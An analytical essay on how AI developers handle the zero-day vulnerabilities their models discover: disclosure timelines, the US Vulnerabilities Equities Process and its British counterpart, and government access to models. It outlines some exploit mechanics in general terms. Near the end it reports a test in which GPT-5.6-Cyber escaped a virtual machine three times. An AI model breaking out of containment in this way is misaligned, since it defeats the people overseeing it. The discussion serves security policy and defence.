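# Whether AI developers should withhold, delay or share with governments the software flaws their models find

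## What an AI developer can do with a flaw its model has found

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend, such as read private data, crash a machine or take control of it. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence services have hunted for these flaws for decades, and finding them used to take rare skill and a lot of time. In 2026 AI models began to find them by the thousand. The companies that run those models now know of many unrepaired flaws in software that other people wrote, and each has to decide whom to tell, in what order and how soon.

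### From discovery to installation

The maintainer of a piece of software is the company or group of volunteers responsible for it and able to fix it. A patch is a corrected piece of the program, which users receive as an update. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainer does not know about, so no patch exists. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a flaw to break into or disrupt a system.

A case from FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, shows the difference between a flaw and an exploit. The flaw was in FreeBSD's file-sharing service, which copied data from incoming network messages into a space with room for 96 bytes but checked only that the data did not exceed 400 bytes. Up to 304 bytes could spill into neighbouring memory. The flaw had been in the code for 17 years. The exploit was a series of six messages that used the spill to add an attacker's key to the list of people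 allowed to log in as administrator. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to look for a vulnerability. The model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain one. Separate copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the highest scores. Each copy reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and runs the program to test the guess. If it finds a bug, it writes a report and a demonstration exploit. Another copy judges whether the bug is real and worth attention. Human security professionals then reproduce the bug and rate its severity, so that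 maintainers are not overwhelmed by doubtful reports.

Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the maintainer about a flaw privately, allowing time for a patch, and then publishing. The private report includes instructions for reproducing the fault and, where possible, a draft fix. Until then, under an embargo, everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details for defenders 30 days after reporting a serious flaw and 45 days after reporting a lesser one, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. These limits apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027 and replace an earlier limit of 90 days.

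A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Because of this risk, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

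### Why the question became pressing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the suspected flaws. One of the patched flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model found it during a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos Preview was also better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous model. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, tested without the browser's outer defences, the previous model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Carlini and colleagues counted 181 from Mythos Preview.

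Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. At first the partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May to let them share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. A verification programme with three tiers of access replaced this arrangement on 6 October, and security teams generally can apply.

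The April figures rested on Anthropic's word and a fairly small sample. Human experts had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of "thousands" applied that rate to findings nobody had yet examined. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that the company withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but that the hash can later prove the document existed. By November, outside firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% as real, although that share includes duplicates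 and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. The claim that the flaws are numerous and mostly genuine has held up. Whether Mythos was unique in April matters less now, because other companies' models plainly do the same work.

The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the model on current, off-the-shelf software and devices. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely deployed open-source database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, but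 OpenAI's own experts reported complete attack chains against a hardened browser and operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

Any company that tests a strong enough model on real software will end up holding zero-days, even if it isn't looking for them. During one OpenAI benchmark built on 20 known flaws, for example, Astra found two unknown ones and used them as part of an exploit.

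Attacks on whole networks have advanced as quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published in December, covers a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

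### A backlog and a decision to keep

Maintainers have not patched flaws as fast as models have found them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its open-source findings showed 37,966 suspected flaws, counted before any check. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, gave the May figures as 1,596 and 97. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled in under six months.

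There are also flaws that no maintainer has heard of. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through that channel. Duplicates and bugs that someone else had already reported explain part of the gap, but Anthropic states that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. By subtraction, about 28,000 other candidates had neither passed an outside review nor reached a maintainer.

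A disclosure backlog consists of flaws that a developer has found but not yet reported or seen fixed. Retention means deliberately keeping a flaw secret from the maintainer so that someone can use it, typically for spying or sabotage. The word "stockpile" covers both, and both are equally valuable to a thief who breaks into the developer's computers, but they differ in purpose and in how they end. More reviewers and more help for maintainers will shrink a backlog, while retention lasts until the holder changes its mind or the secret gets out. A backlog can also start to work like retention without any formal decision, for instance if a company lets a government agency use findings that it has not yet reported.

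### Four choices

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that a private company that controls such a model acts much like a regulator, because it sets the terms of disclosure and access. The company can do four things with a confirmed flaw.

It can tell the maintainer at once. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure and the default in Anthropic's policy.

An AI developer can delay disclosing a flaw or withhold it. Withholding means keeping a finding from the public or the maintainer for any reason, including safety. A company might wait because many affected devices cannot take an update, or because the maintainer has no time to fix the flaw. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May.

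The developer can send the flaw to a civilian cyber agency, which in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is defence. Such an agency may act as a clearinghouse, which collects reports of flaws, checks and ranks them, and coordinates repairs, as Gold Eagle is meant to do.

An AI developer can also let an intelligence agency see the flaw first. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and helps protect American government systems, so it has reasons both to use a flaw and to have it fixed. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to weigh such reasons and decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows of or keep it for its own use.

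Sending a flaw to either agency counts as government-first routing only if the developer tells the agency before the maintainer, or doesn't tell the maintainer at all. A company that writes to CISA and the maintainer on the same day gives up very little. The order of the messages and any promise of silence attached to them matter more than who receives them.

### Sharing a flaw and sharing the model

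A developer that shares a flaw with a government agency tells it about one weakness in one piece of software. If the developer shares the model instead, the agency can look for flaws in any software it chooses, and the developer may never learn what it finds. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers, so it doesn't require a government user to tell anyone about the flaws it finds.

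Most press coverage of Anthropic and US agencies in 2026 concerned access to models. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, Axios reported that CISA had no access. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that the NSA was using the model for attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to another model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

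Defense One (2026) reported that CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in June, but without clear White House guidance on how to use it. iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* reported that the agency was scanning government code with Mythos by July. These accounts suggest that an agency with the model has less need to ask Anthropic for the unpatched flaws it has found. They are poor evidence that Anthropic shares these flaws with intelligence agencies.

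### One flaw, four timetables

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer's model finds a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. Two volunteers maintain the library, and web servers, phones and hospital equipment contain copies of it. The flaw lets anyone who can send one of these machines a specially made file run commands on it without a password. The example is hypothetical but plausible, since Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use.

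The model reports the flaw on day 0 and a human reviewer confirms it on day 5. The table assumes that the volunteers need two weeks to write a patch, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious bugs. That may be optimistic, since the average presumably reflects only bugs that someone had already fixed. The 30 days between the patch and the release of full details follow Anthropic's policy. The agencies' waiting times and the 90 days of withholding are assumptions made for this example.

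| Day | Maintainer first | Withheld for 90 days | Civilian agency first | Intelligence agency first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Volunteers get the report; embargo begins | Developer tells nobody | CISA gets the report | NSA gets the report |
| 12 | Volunteers work on a patch | No outsider knows | CISA alerts the volunteers | NSA studies the flaw |
| 19 | Patch comes out | No outsider knows | Volunteers work on a patch | NSA studies the flaw |
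| 26 | Users install it | No outsider knows | Patch comes out | NSA studies the flaw |
| 35 | Users install it | No outsider knows | Users install it | Government decides: disclose or keep |
| 49 | Full details appear | No outsider knows | Users install it | Patch comes out, or the flaw stays secret |
| 56 | Slow users remain exposed | No outsider knows | Full details appear | Users install the patch, or none exists |
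| 95 | Slow users remain exposed | Volunteers get the report | Slow users remain exposed | Full details are public, or the flaw stays secret |
| 109 | Slow users remain exposed | Patch comes out | Slow users remain exposed | No change |

Two events could change the first timetable. If the volunteers never answer, under Anthropic's policy the developer would turn to an outside coordinator on day 20 and publish on day 35, whether or not there is a patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target shrinks to seven days, which could be extended by seven more. If the developer reports the flaw to an agency first, or to nobody, neither deadline protects the library's users until the volunteers hear of the flaw, unless the developer has set its own limit.

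## How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw, and whether the procedure suits a company

If the NSA heard of the flaw in the compression library before the volunteers did, officials from ten departments and agencies could help decide whether to tell them, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. American officials use "equity" to mean a stake in a decision. The NSA may want a flaw for spying, for instance, while the Treasury worries about banks that run the same software. The process gives the agencies a shared timetable and a list of questions. It binds only government agencies, but it is the most detailed public procedure of its kind, which makes it an obvious model for an AI company with thousands of unreported flaws.

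### From a secret policy to a public charter

Some of the pressure for a procedure came from inside the NSA. According to Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), its hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's vendor. In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a cybersecurity directive, which led to a working group of agencies that recommended a common process for such cases. The first policy took effect on 16 February 2010, and the government kept it secret.

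In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Anyone could use the flaw to read fragments of a server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, backed the denial. The ODNI also told the public that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process existed and favoured disclosure.

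Daniel was then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and on 28 April he published a blog post explaining how the government made these decisions. He argued that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would leave Americans unprotected, but that disclosing a flaw could mean losing intelligence that might stop an attack. He listed nine questions for any agency that wanted to keep a flaw. Most were about the danger of keeping it, such as how widely people used the software, how much harm an enemy could do, and whether the government would notice if someone else exploited the flaw. Others were about how badly the agency needed the intelligence and whether it had another way to get it. One was whether the agency could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. An agency that did so would later count the flaw as disclosed, and the count would not show that the agency had used it first.

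The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the 2010 policy and obtained a redacted copy in 2015. In 2017, criminals and foreign states were attacking computers with EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. Allegations that major attacks had used flaws the government withheld helped force the White House to release the full policy, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

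The result was the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, dated 15 November. A White House statement, reproduced by Sauter (2017) in *Document*, stressed how much of what Americans value had moved to digital systems in the previous 25 years. Campaigners welcomed the publication. In New America's Open Technology Institute's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), the policy analyst Andi Wilson thanked the government for the information, while the institute called the process highly secretive and in need of reform. Congress considered a bill that year to write the process into law but did not pass it, so the charter remains executive branch policy, which a president can rewrite without a vote.

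### How a flaw moves through the process

Under the charter, agencies should disclose the flaws they discover unless the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. In practice, "newly discovered" covers anything found since the 2010 policy took effect. The charter counts a flaw as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. The rules cover commercial, open-source and industrial software, and they apply to government contractors as well as staff.

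The agency that holds the flaw sends a submission to the NSA, which is the executive secretariat. The submission describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disseminating the information (telling the vendor in the expectation of a patch) or restricting it (keeping it inside the government, and possibly among its partners). Under the charter, agencies are to submit "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline.

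The secretariat then notifies the other participants within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. An agency that objects has seven business days to look for a compromise with the submitting agency and the secretariat. Unsettled cases go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner in an emergency.

The board's members come from the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice. The NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, take part through Defense. CISA, created a year after the charter, belongs to Homeland Security. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency on the losing side can appeal through the committees of the National Security Council. A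 White House official directs the process.

Once the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. The agency should also follow up, and report back if the vendor ignores the flaw or moves too slowly. If the government restricts a flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until someone discloses it, the public learns of it or a fix makes it harmless.

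If an agency objects to a submission, the agencies can't agree on a compromise, and the case just misses a board meeting, the vendor hears of the flaw roughly two months after the submission, even if nobody appeals. The first three steps take 13 business days, the wait for the next meeting takes about a month, and notifying the vendor takes up to seven more business days.

The NSA's double role has drawn criticism since 2017. It keeps the records and circulates the cases, but it probably also submits many of the flaws and has the strongest reasons to keep them secret. As a safeguard, the charter lets nine other departments and agencies see each submission and object, but this works only for flaws that somebody submits.

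### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter sorts the considerations into four groups. The first and longest concerns defence. It covers where and how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how severe the consequences would be, and how likely a hostile group is to find the flaw for itself. It also covers whether users could protect themselves by changing a setting and whether the government could detect an attack.

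Several of the defensive questions in the annex can count against disclosure. They include whether adversaries would reverse-engineer the patch and attack people who had not installed it, whether enough users would install the patch to outweigh the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers, and what share of systems would stay unpatched for more than a year. Even a government with no interest in spying would have to answer these questions, and an AI developer has to answer them too.

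The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. Agencies consider what the flaw has yielded or might yield, whether it helps against high-priority targets, whether they have another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods. The third and fourth groups cover how industry and foreign governments, respectively, would react if they learned that the government had known of the flaw.

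The charter attaches no numbers to these questions, so two boards could answer them all identically and still disagree about how many exposed hospitals outweigh one good source of intelligence. But to answer them, an agency that wants to keep a flaw has to state its reasons in front of departments that would bear the risk.

The board also has options between full disclosure and keeping the flaw secret. The government can publish advice that protects users without revealing the flaw, limit how its own agencies use it, warn allied governments through classified channels, or inform the vendor indirectly.

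### Exceptions, and flaws that come from an AI developer

The charter exempts some flaws from the ordinary review because agreements with partners, including non-disclosure agreements with companies or foreign governments, may limit what the United States can reveal. It makes a similar allowance for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. The agency that holds an exempt flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn how many such flaws each agency holds, but cannot debate each one.

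An agency can also avoid the process by not learning the details it would have to submit. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, and Apple did not learn how it was done. The FBI said it had bought the use of the method but not the rights to its technical details, so it did not know enough about any underlying flaw to put it through the process.

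Whether a flaw found by an AI developer would enter the process depends mainly on whom the developer tells and on what terms. The charter is not entirely clear on whether a tip from a company counts. Its opening sentence covers flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which would include such a tip, but its statement of purpose refers to flaws the government itself discovered. The broader reading fits the policy's aim better, and the table below follows it.

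| What the developer does | Does the maintainer know? | Does the flaw enter the VEP? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the maintainer, then an agency | Yes | No. The charter treats it as publicly known |
| Tells only a civilian clearinghouse | Not yet | It meets the entry tests, but the clearinghouse exists to get it fixed |
| Tells only the NSA, with no conditions | No | Yes. The NSA may recommend keeping it |
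| Tells only the NSA, under an agreement that forbids disclosure | No | Probably not in the ordinary way. The partner exception applies |
| Gives the NSA a model, which finds the flaw | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |

A developer that tells the maintainer first takes the decision away from the board. The NSA could still use the flaw until users install a patch, but it could no longer keep the flaw secret from the maintainer. If the developer goes to the NSA first, a routine confidentiality clause in the contract, written to protect the company, could remove the flaw from review by the other agencies. The developer could instead reserve the right to tell the maintainer on a fixed date, whatever the government decides.

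Gold Eagle, a voluntary civilian clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409, raises a milder version of the problem. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says it sends out its findings through a coordinated disclosure programme, which leaves little for an equities board to decide. The order itself was less definite, and in June *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure advocacy group disclose.io, objected that it required the government to assess what AI models can do but set no route for disclosing the flaws those models find. The group has an interest in making this objection because it offers to provide such a route. The programme Wiley describes answers part of the objection, but an agency can change a programme more easily than a president's order.

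The charter covers flaws that an agency finds using a company's model. If the NSA uses Mythos Preview to find a zero-day in a foreign router, the flaw is newly discovered and unknown to the vendor, so the NSA should submit it for review. The board's members would see the case, but Anthropic probably would not.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years the best-known figure came from the NSA, which said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. In the remaining cases, it said, the vendor had fixed the flaw first or national security required secrecy. The NSA gave no totals or dates and did not say whether it had used the flaws before disclosing them. Healey estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days, rather than hundreds or thousands.

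A 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The report must state how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they found but excluded from review, and how many they disclosed. A short appendix must be unclassified. Senator Ron Wyden published the first appendix to reach the public, and it attracted little notice.

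According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public through the process in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). Of these, 29 were new submissions. The other ten had first come up in earlier years, and the government disclosed them after reconsidering. The figures don't show whether these ten were still useful to the agencies when they were disclosed.

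The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept. Disclosing 39 flaws would show a strong lean towards disclosure if agencies had submitted 43, but a strong lean towards keeping flaws if they had submitted 400. The appendix also omits the exempted flaws, their severity, the products affected and the time between discovery and disclosure. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that vendors are known to have patched, which ODNI reported as unknown. That is a poor answer, because the process discloses flaws to get them patched and, under its charter, agencies are supposed to follow up with vendors.

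Anthropic publishes more than that on its dashboard, which counts the flaws at each stage from suspicion to patch. Publishing is easier for the company in one respect, because it isn't hiding operations from their targets. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a process is more accountable simply because a government runs it. Congress sees figures that the public doesn't, and the public can't judge whether Congress acts on them.

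### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an account of its own Equities Process in November 2018, which also starts from a preference for disclosure. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If the panel cannot agree or wants to keep the flaw, the case goes to a more senior board. Hard cases can go up to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs a separate oversight committee. The British weigh whether a fix is possible, how much they need the flaw for operations, and how much risk it poses to users in Britain and allied countries. They review each retained flaw at least once a year.

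The British process differs from the American one mainly in who takes part. GCHQ and its sister agencies decide largely among themselves, without the ministries responsible for business or energy. Britain also openly exempts flaws in software that the vendor no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody will fix them. An AI company will find many such flaws. The exemption suits an agency that wants to use the flaw, but it doesn't help the people who still run the software, who might want to know that they should switch it off.

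An AI developer can copy the British arrangement more easily than the American one, which relies on ten government departments. The developer can have engineers review each case first, send the hard ones to senior staff, and put someone whose job is defence in charge of checking the results.

### What a flood of flaws does to the process

Healey and Daniel argue that the flood of flaws found by AI requires the United States to change how it retains flaws for offensive operations, and their title calls for moving beyond the existing process. Their view carries some weight because Daniel ran that process from the White House and defended it in public after Heartbleed. The policy paper that the security company Rapid7 took to a White House consultation in June also calls for an updated VEP, among other reforms. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) argues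 that many of the systems defenders rely on are built for flaws discovered at human speed and in manageable numbers.

An early September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws by late August, of which maintainers were known to have patched 421. By 2 November the company's dashboard showed 5,087 reports, an increase of more than 200 a week. In an average week, then, Anthropic sent out more reports than the VEP would in five years at its 2023 pace. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's total includes flaws too minor to be useful for spying, but it gives an idea of how many flaws might reach the VEP's secretariat if agencies ran similar models at full capacity.

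Suppose agencies submitted 6,000 flaws in a year, about as many as outside firms had confirmed for Anthropic by November. If the agencies agreed on 95% of them without a meeting, the board would still have 300 disputes to settle, or 25 at each monthly session. Specialists in up to ten departments would have to read the other 5,700 closely enough to know they had no objection. Every flaw the board restricted would also come back for review a year later, along with the new cases.

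Overload would favor secrecy, because a flaw stays secret while it waits for a decision, even if nobody has decided to keep it. Anthropic's deadlines have the opposite effect, because once a report has gone to a maintainer, the details become public on a set date if nobody acts. If the VEP is to handle a large increase in flaws, it probably needs a similar rule, under which a flaw is disclosed automatically unless an agency has argued for keeping it secret by the deadline.

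A yearly review also looks slow now. Under the charter, the board considers how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. That likelihood can change each time somebody releases a better model, so a judgment that a flaw is safe to keep might be wrong within a few months.

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey argues that near-term AI may return security to an era when widespread flaws, rather than deceptive intrusions, caused most incidents. His example is SQL Slammer, a worm that crippled internet traffic in January 2003. The investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched, even though Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier. If Healey is right, the defensive half of the charter deserves more weight than it had in 2017, and so do its questions about whether anyone will install the fix.

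Melissa Hathaway, who led work on cybersecurity policy under Presidents Bush and Obama, puts repairing flaws ahead of any reform of the equities board. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* reprinted the abstract of her paper, *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI*, on 1 June 2026. Hathaway argues that software companies spent decades rushing out products and leaving flaws to be fixed later, and that AI is now exposing those flaws. She sees a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as the United States and China both develop AI that can find flaws. She wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations to work together, nationally and internationally, to speed up repairs, coordinate large-scale patching and invest in tools that repair code automatically.

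One reader of the blog complained that Hathaway gives defenders a window of 12 to 24 months without explaining where the figure comes from. Another disputed her claim that software flaws cause over 90% of successful intrusions, and thought stolen passwords were a bigger problem. A third, Clive Robinson, expected a large initial clean-up, after which far fewer flaws would be found, because he thought the models were finding minor variations on known mistakes.

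Robinson's objection matters most for the VEP. If the surge in flaws is temporary, the government needs temporary staff and a few emergency rules, but if it continues, the government needs to redesign the process. Robinson was probably right that old code contains a finite supply of easy flaws. But his view that AI systems were a long way from finding anything new is outdated given the models of late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardened network, which had no planted weaknesses. People also keep writing new software, much of it with AI. The government would therefore be unwise to plan for a brief surge.

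### Which parts suit a company

The VEP weighs the benefit of disclosing a flaw so it can be fixed against the benefit of keeping it for intelligence work. An AI developer has no intelligence mission, so if it answered the charter's questions honestly, it would have to leave those about operational value blank, and the preference for disclosure would settle most cases immediately.

A company could guess what the NSA needs, or ask, but neither works well. The company can't see classified targets or know whether an agency has another way in, and the NSA would be giving advice about its own interests. A company that holds a flaw back because an agency might want it is in effect making a decision that the charter assigns to ten departments, with far less information than they have. Keeping flaws may have real value, but that gives a company no basis for judging a particular case.

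Under the charter, officials also weigh American interests. They consider foreigners mainly by asking how foreign governments would react if they learned that the US had kept a flaw secret. An AI developer has customers in many countries and finds flaws in software that is maintained and used around the world. A hospital in Munich that runs the compression library has the same claim to a patch as one in Ohio. If foreign customers believed that the company told American intelligence agencies first, they would have good reason to switch to a competitor.

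Commercial conflicts are harder to handle. Anthropic's launch partners for Glasswing included Google, which sells a competing model, and Microsoft. A developer might report a paying customer's flaws sooner than a rival's, hold back a striking discovery for a product launch, or try to please an agency that buys its services. The NSA has a comparable conflict because it is both secretariat and interested party, so the charter gives other agencies a vote. A company has no similar check unless it brings in outsiders. It could ask an independent reviewer to approve any delay, and it could exclude its sales and government-relations staff from the decision.

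A company must also make decisions about flaws that the VEP would not consider. On 26 August the security firm Trail of Bits described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain it. According to *Policy Pulse*'s summary, the model first escaped by writing its own exploit for a flaw that was already public. In the second escape, it combined a known flaw with another that the maintainers had fixed but never given an official identifier. Only the third relied on zero-days. The flaws used in the first two escapes would not qualify for the VEP, because the vendors already knew of them. A developer can't ignore them, because it holds working attacks against everyone who has not updated.

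The defensive questions apply to a company almost unchanged, because a developer can find out the answers. For the compression library, the company knows that servers, phones and hospital equipment contain the code, and that an attacker needs no password. It can assume that another strong model would find the flaw. The volunteers can write a patch in about two weeks. Most phones and servers will install it, but some hospital equipment may never get it. These answers favour telling the volunteers at once and publishing advice for hospitals alongside the patch, perhaps to block compressed files from outside. The answers would be different if the flaw existed only in equipment that nobody could update, since attackers could learn from a patch that protected almost no one.

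Much of the procedure is also worth copying. The charter requires a written recommendation for each flaw, gives objectors a few days to respond, sends disputes to more senior people, and makes someone check whether the vendor acted. A company that has found thousands of flaws can't hold a meeting about each one, but it can report every confirmed flaw by default and review only proposals to delay. Anyone who wants a delay would have to name the harm that early disclosure would cause, set an end date, and defend the delay again if that date passes. The end date should be weeks away rather than a year. The company should also publish how many flaws it is holding back, a figure missing from the government's own report.

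## The case for telling the maintainer first

A company that reports every confirmed flaw by default still has to decide whom to tell first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google normally start with the maintainer, and the arguments for doing so predate the use of AI to find flaws.

Only the maintainer can fix the flaw for everyone. Anyone can write a patch for an open-source program, but the maintainer decides what goes into the official version, which other companies copy into their products. Outsiders usually don't even have the source code for commercial software. A government agency that hears about the flaw first can warn people and offer advice, but it still has to contact the maintainer to get the flaw fixed.

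Every extra recipient might also leak the flaw. Suppose each organisation that knows of it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the patch comes out. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2% for two organisations, the finder and the maintainer, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100. The 1% is only illustrative, and some organisations keep secrets much better than others, but telling many careful organisations can still be riskier than telling a few careless ones.

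The other two arguments are for staying neutral between governments. People in rival countries run the same software, so a developer that tells one government about a flaw first gives that government time to protect itself, or to attack, before anyone else knows. A project's maintainers often live in different countries, and they may stop cooperating with a developer that does this.

AI developers need maintainers' cooperation. Anthropic's dashboard counts reports to 680 open-source projects. The company can search public code without permission, but it needs maintainers to answer its messages and release the fixes. A maintainer who suspected Anthropic of working for an intelligence agency would have to check every draft patch it sent for a planted weakness, and might refuse them all. For closed-source software, Anthropic's policy covers only research it is authorised to do, so a vendor that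 loses confidence in the company can refuse permission.

So far this loss of cooperation is a prediction. Some maintainers have stopped accepting AI-generated reports, but Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, attributes this to the number of reports. Anthropic's work with maintainers also continued after the news in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and the number of Anthropic's findings known to be patched rose more than sixfold between May and November. But those maintainers had no particular reason to think that the NSA saw reports about their projects before they did, and sending reports to governments first would give them one.

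### What the companies have promised

The three companies' published rules agree on who should be told first but differ on almost everything else. Google's rules in the table come from *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* (2025) and earlier policies by Project Zero, its team that hunts for zero-days.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Maintainer, "as soon as possible" | Maintainer, privately by default | Maintainer |
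| Deadline for publishing | 30 or 45 days from January 2027; 90 days until then | "We do not commit to strict publication timelines" | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline |
| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | No fixed rule | 14 days if a patch is nearly ready |
| Exceptions | "Compelling security-related reason"; very complex repairs; active attacks | Active attacks; unresponsive maintainer; legal duty; public interest | Seven days if attackers are using the flaw |
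| Telling governments | No clause | May tell CISA and similar bodies | No clause in the 2025 announcement |
| Keeping a flaw for the company's own use | No clause | No clause, but staff check whether OpenAI runs the affected software | No clause in the 2025 announcement |

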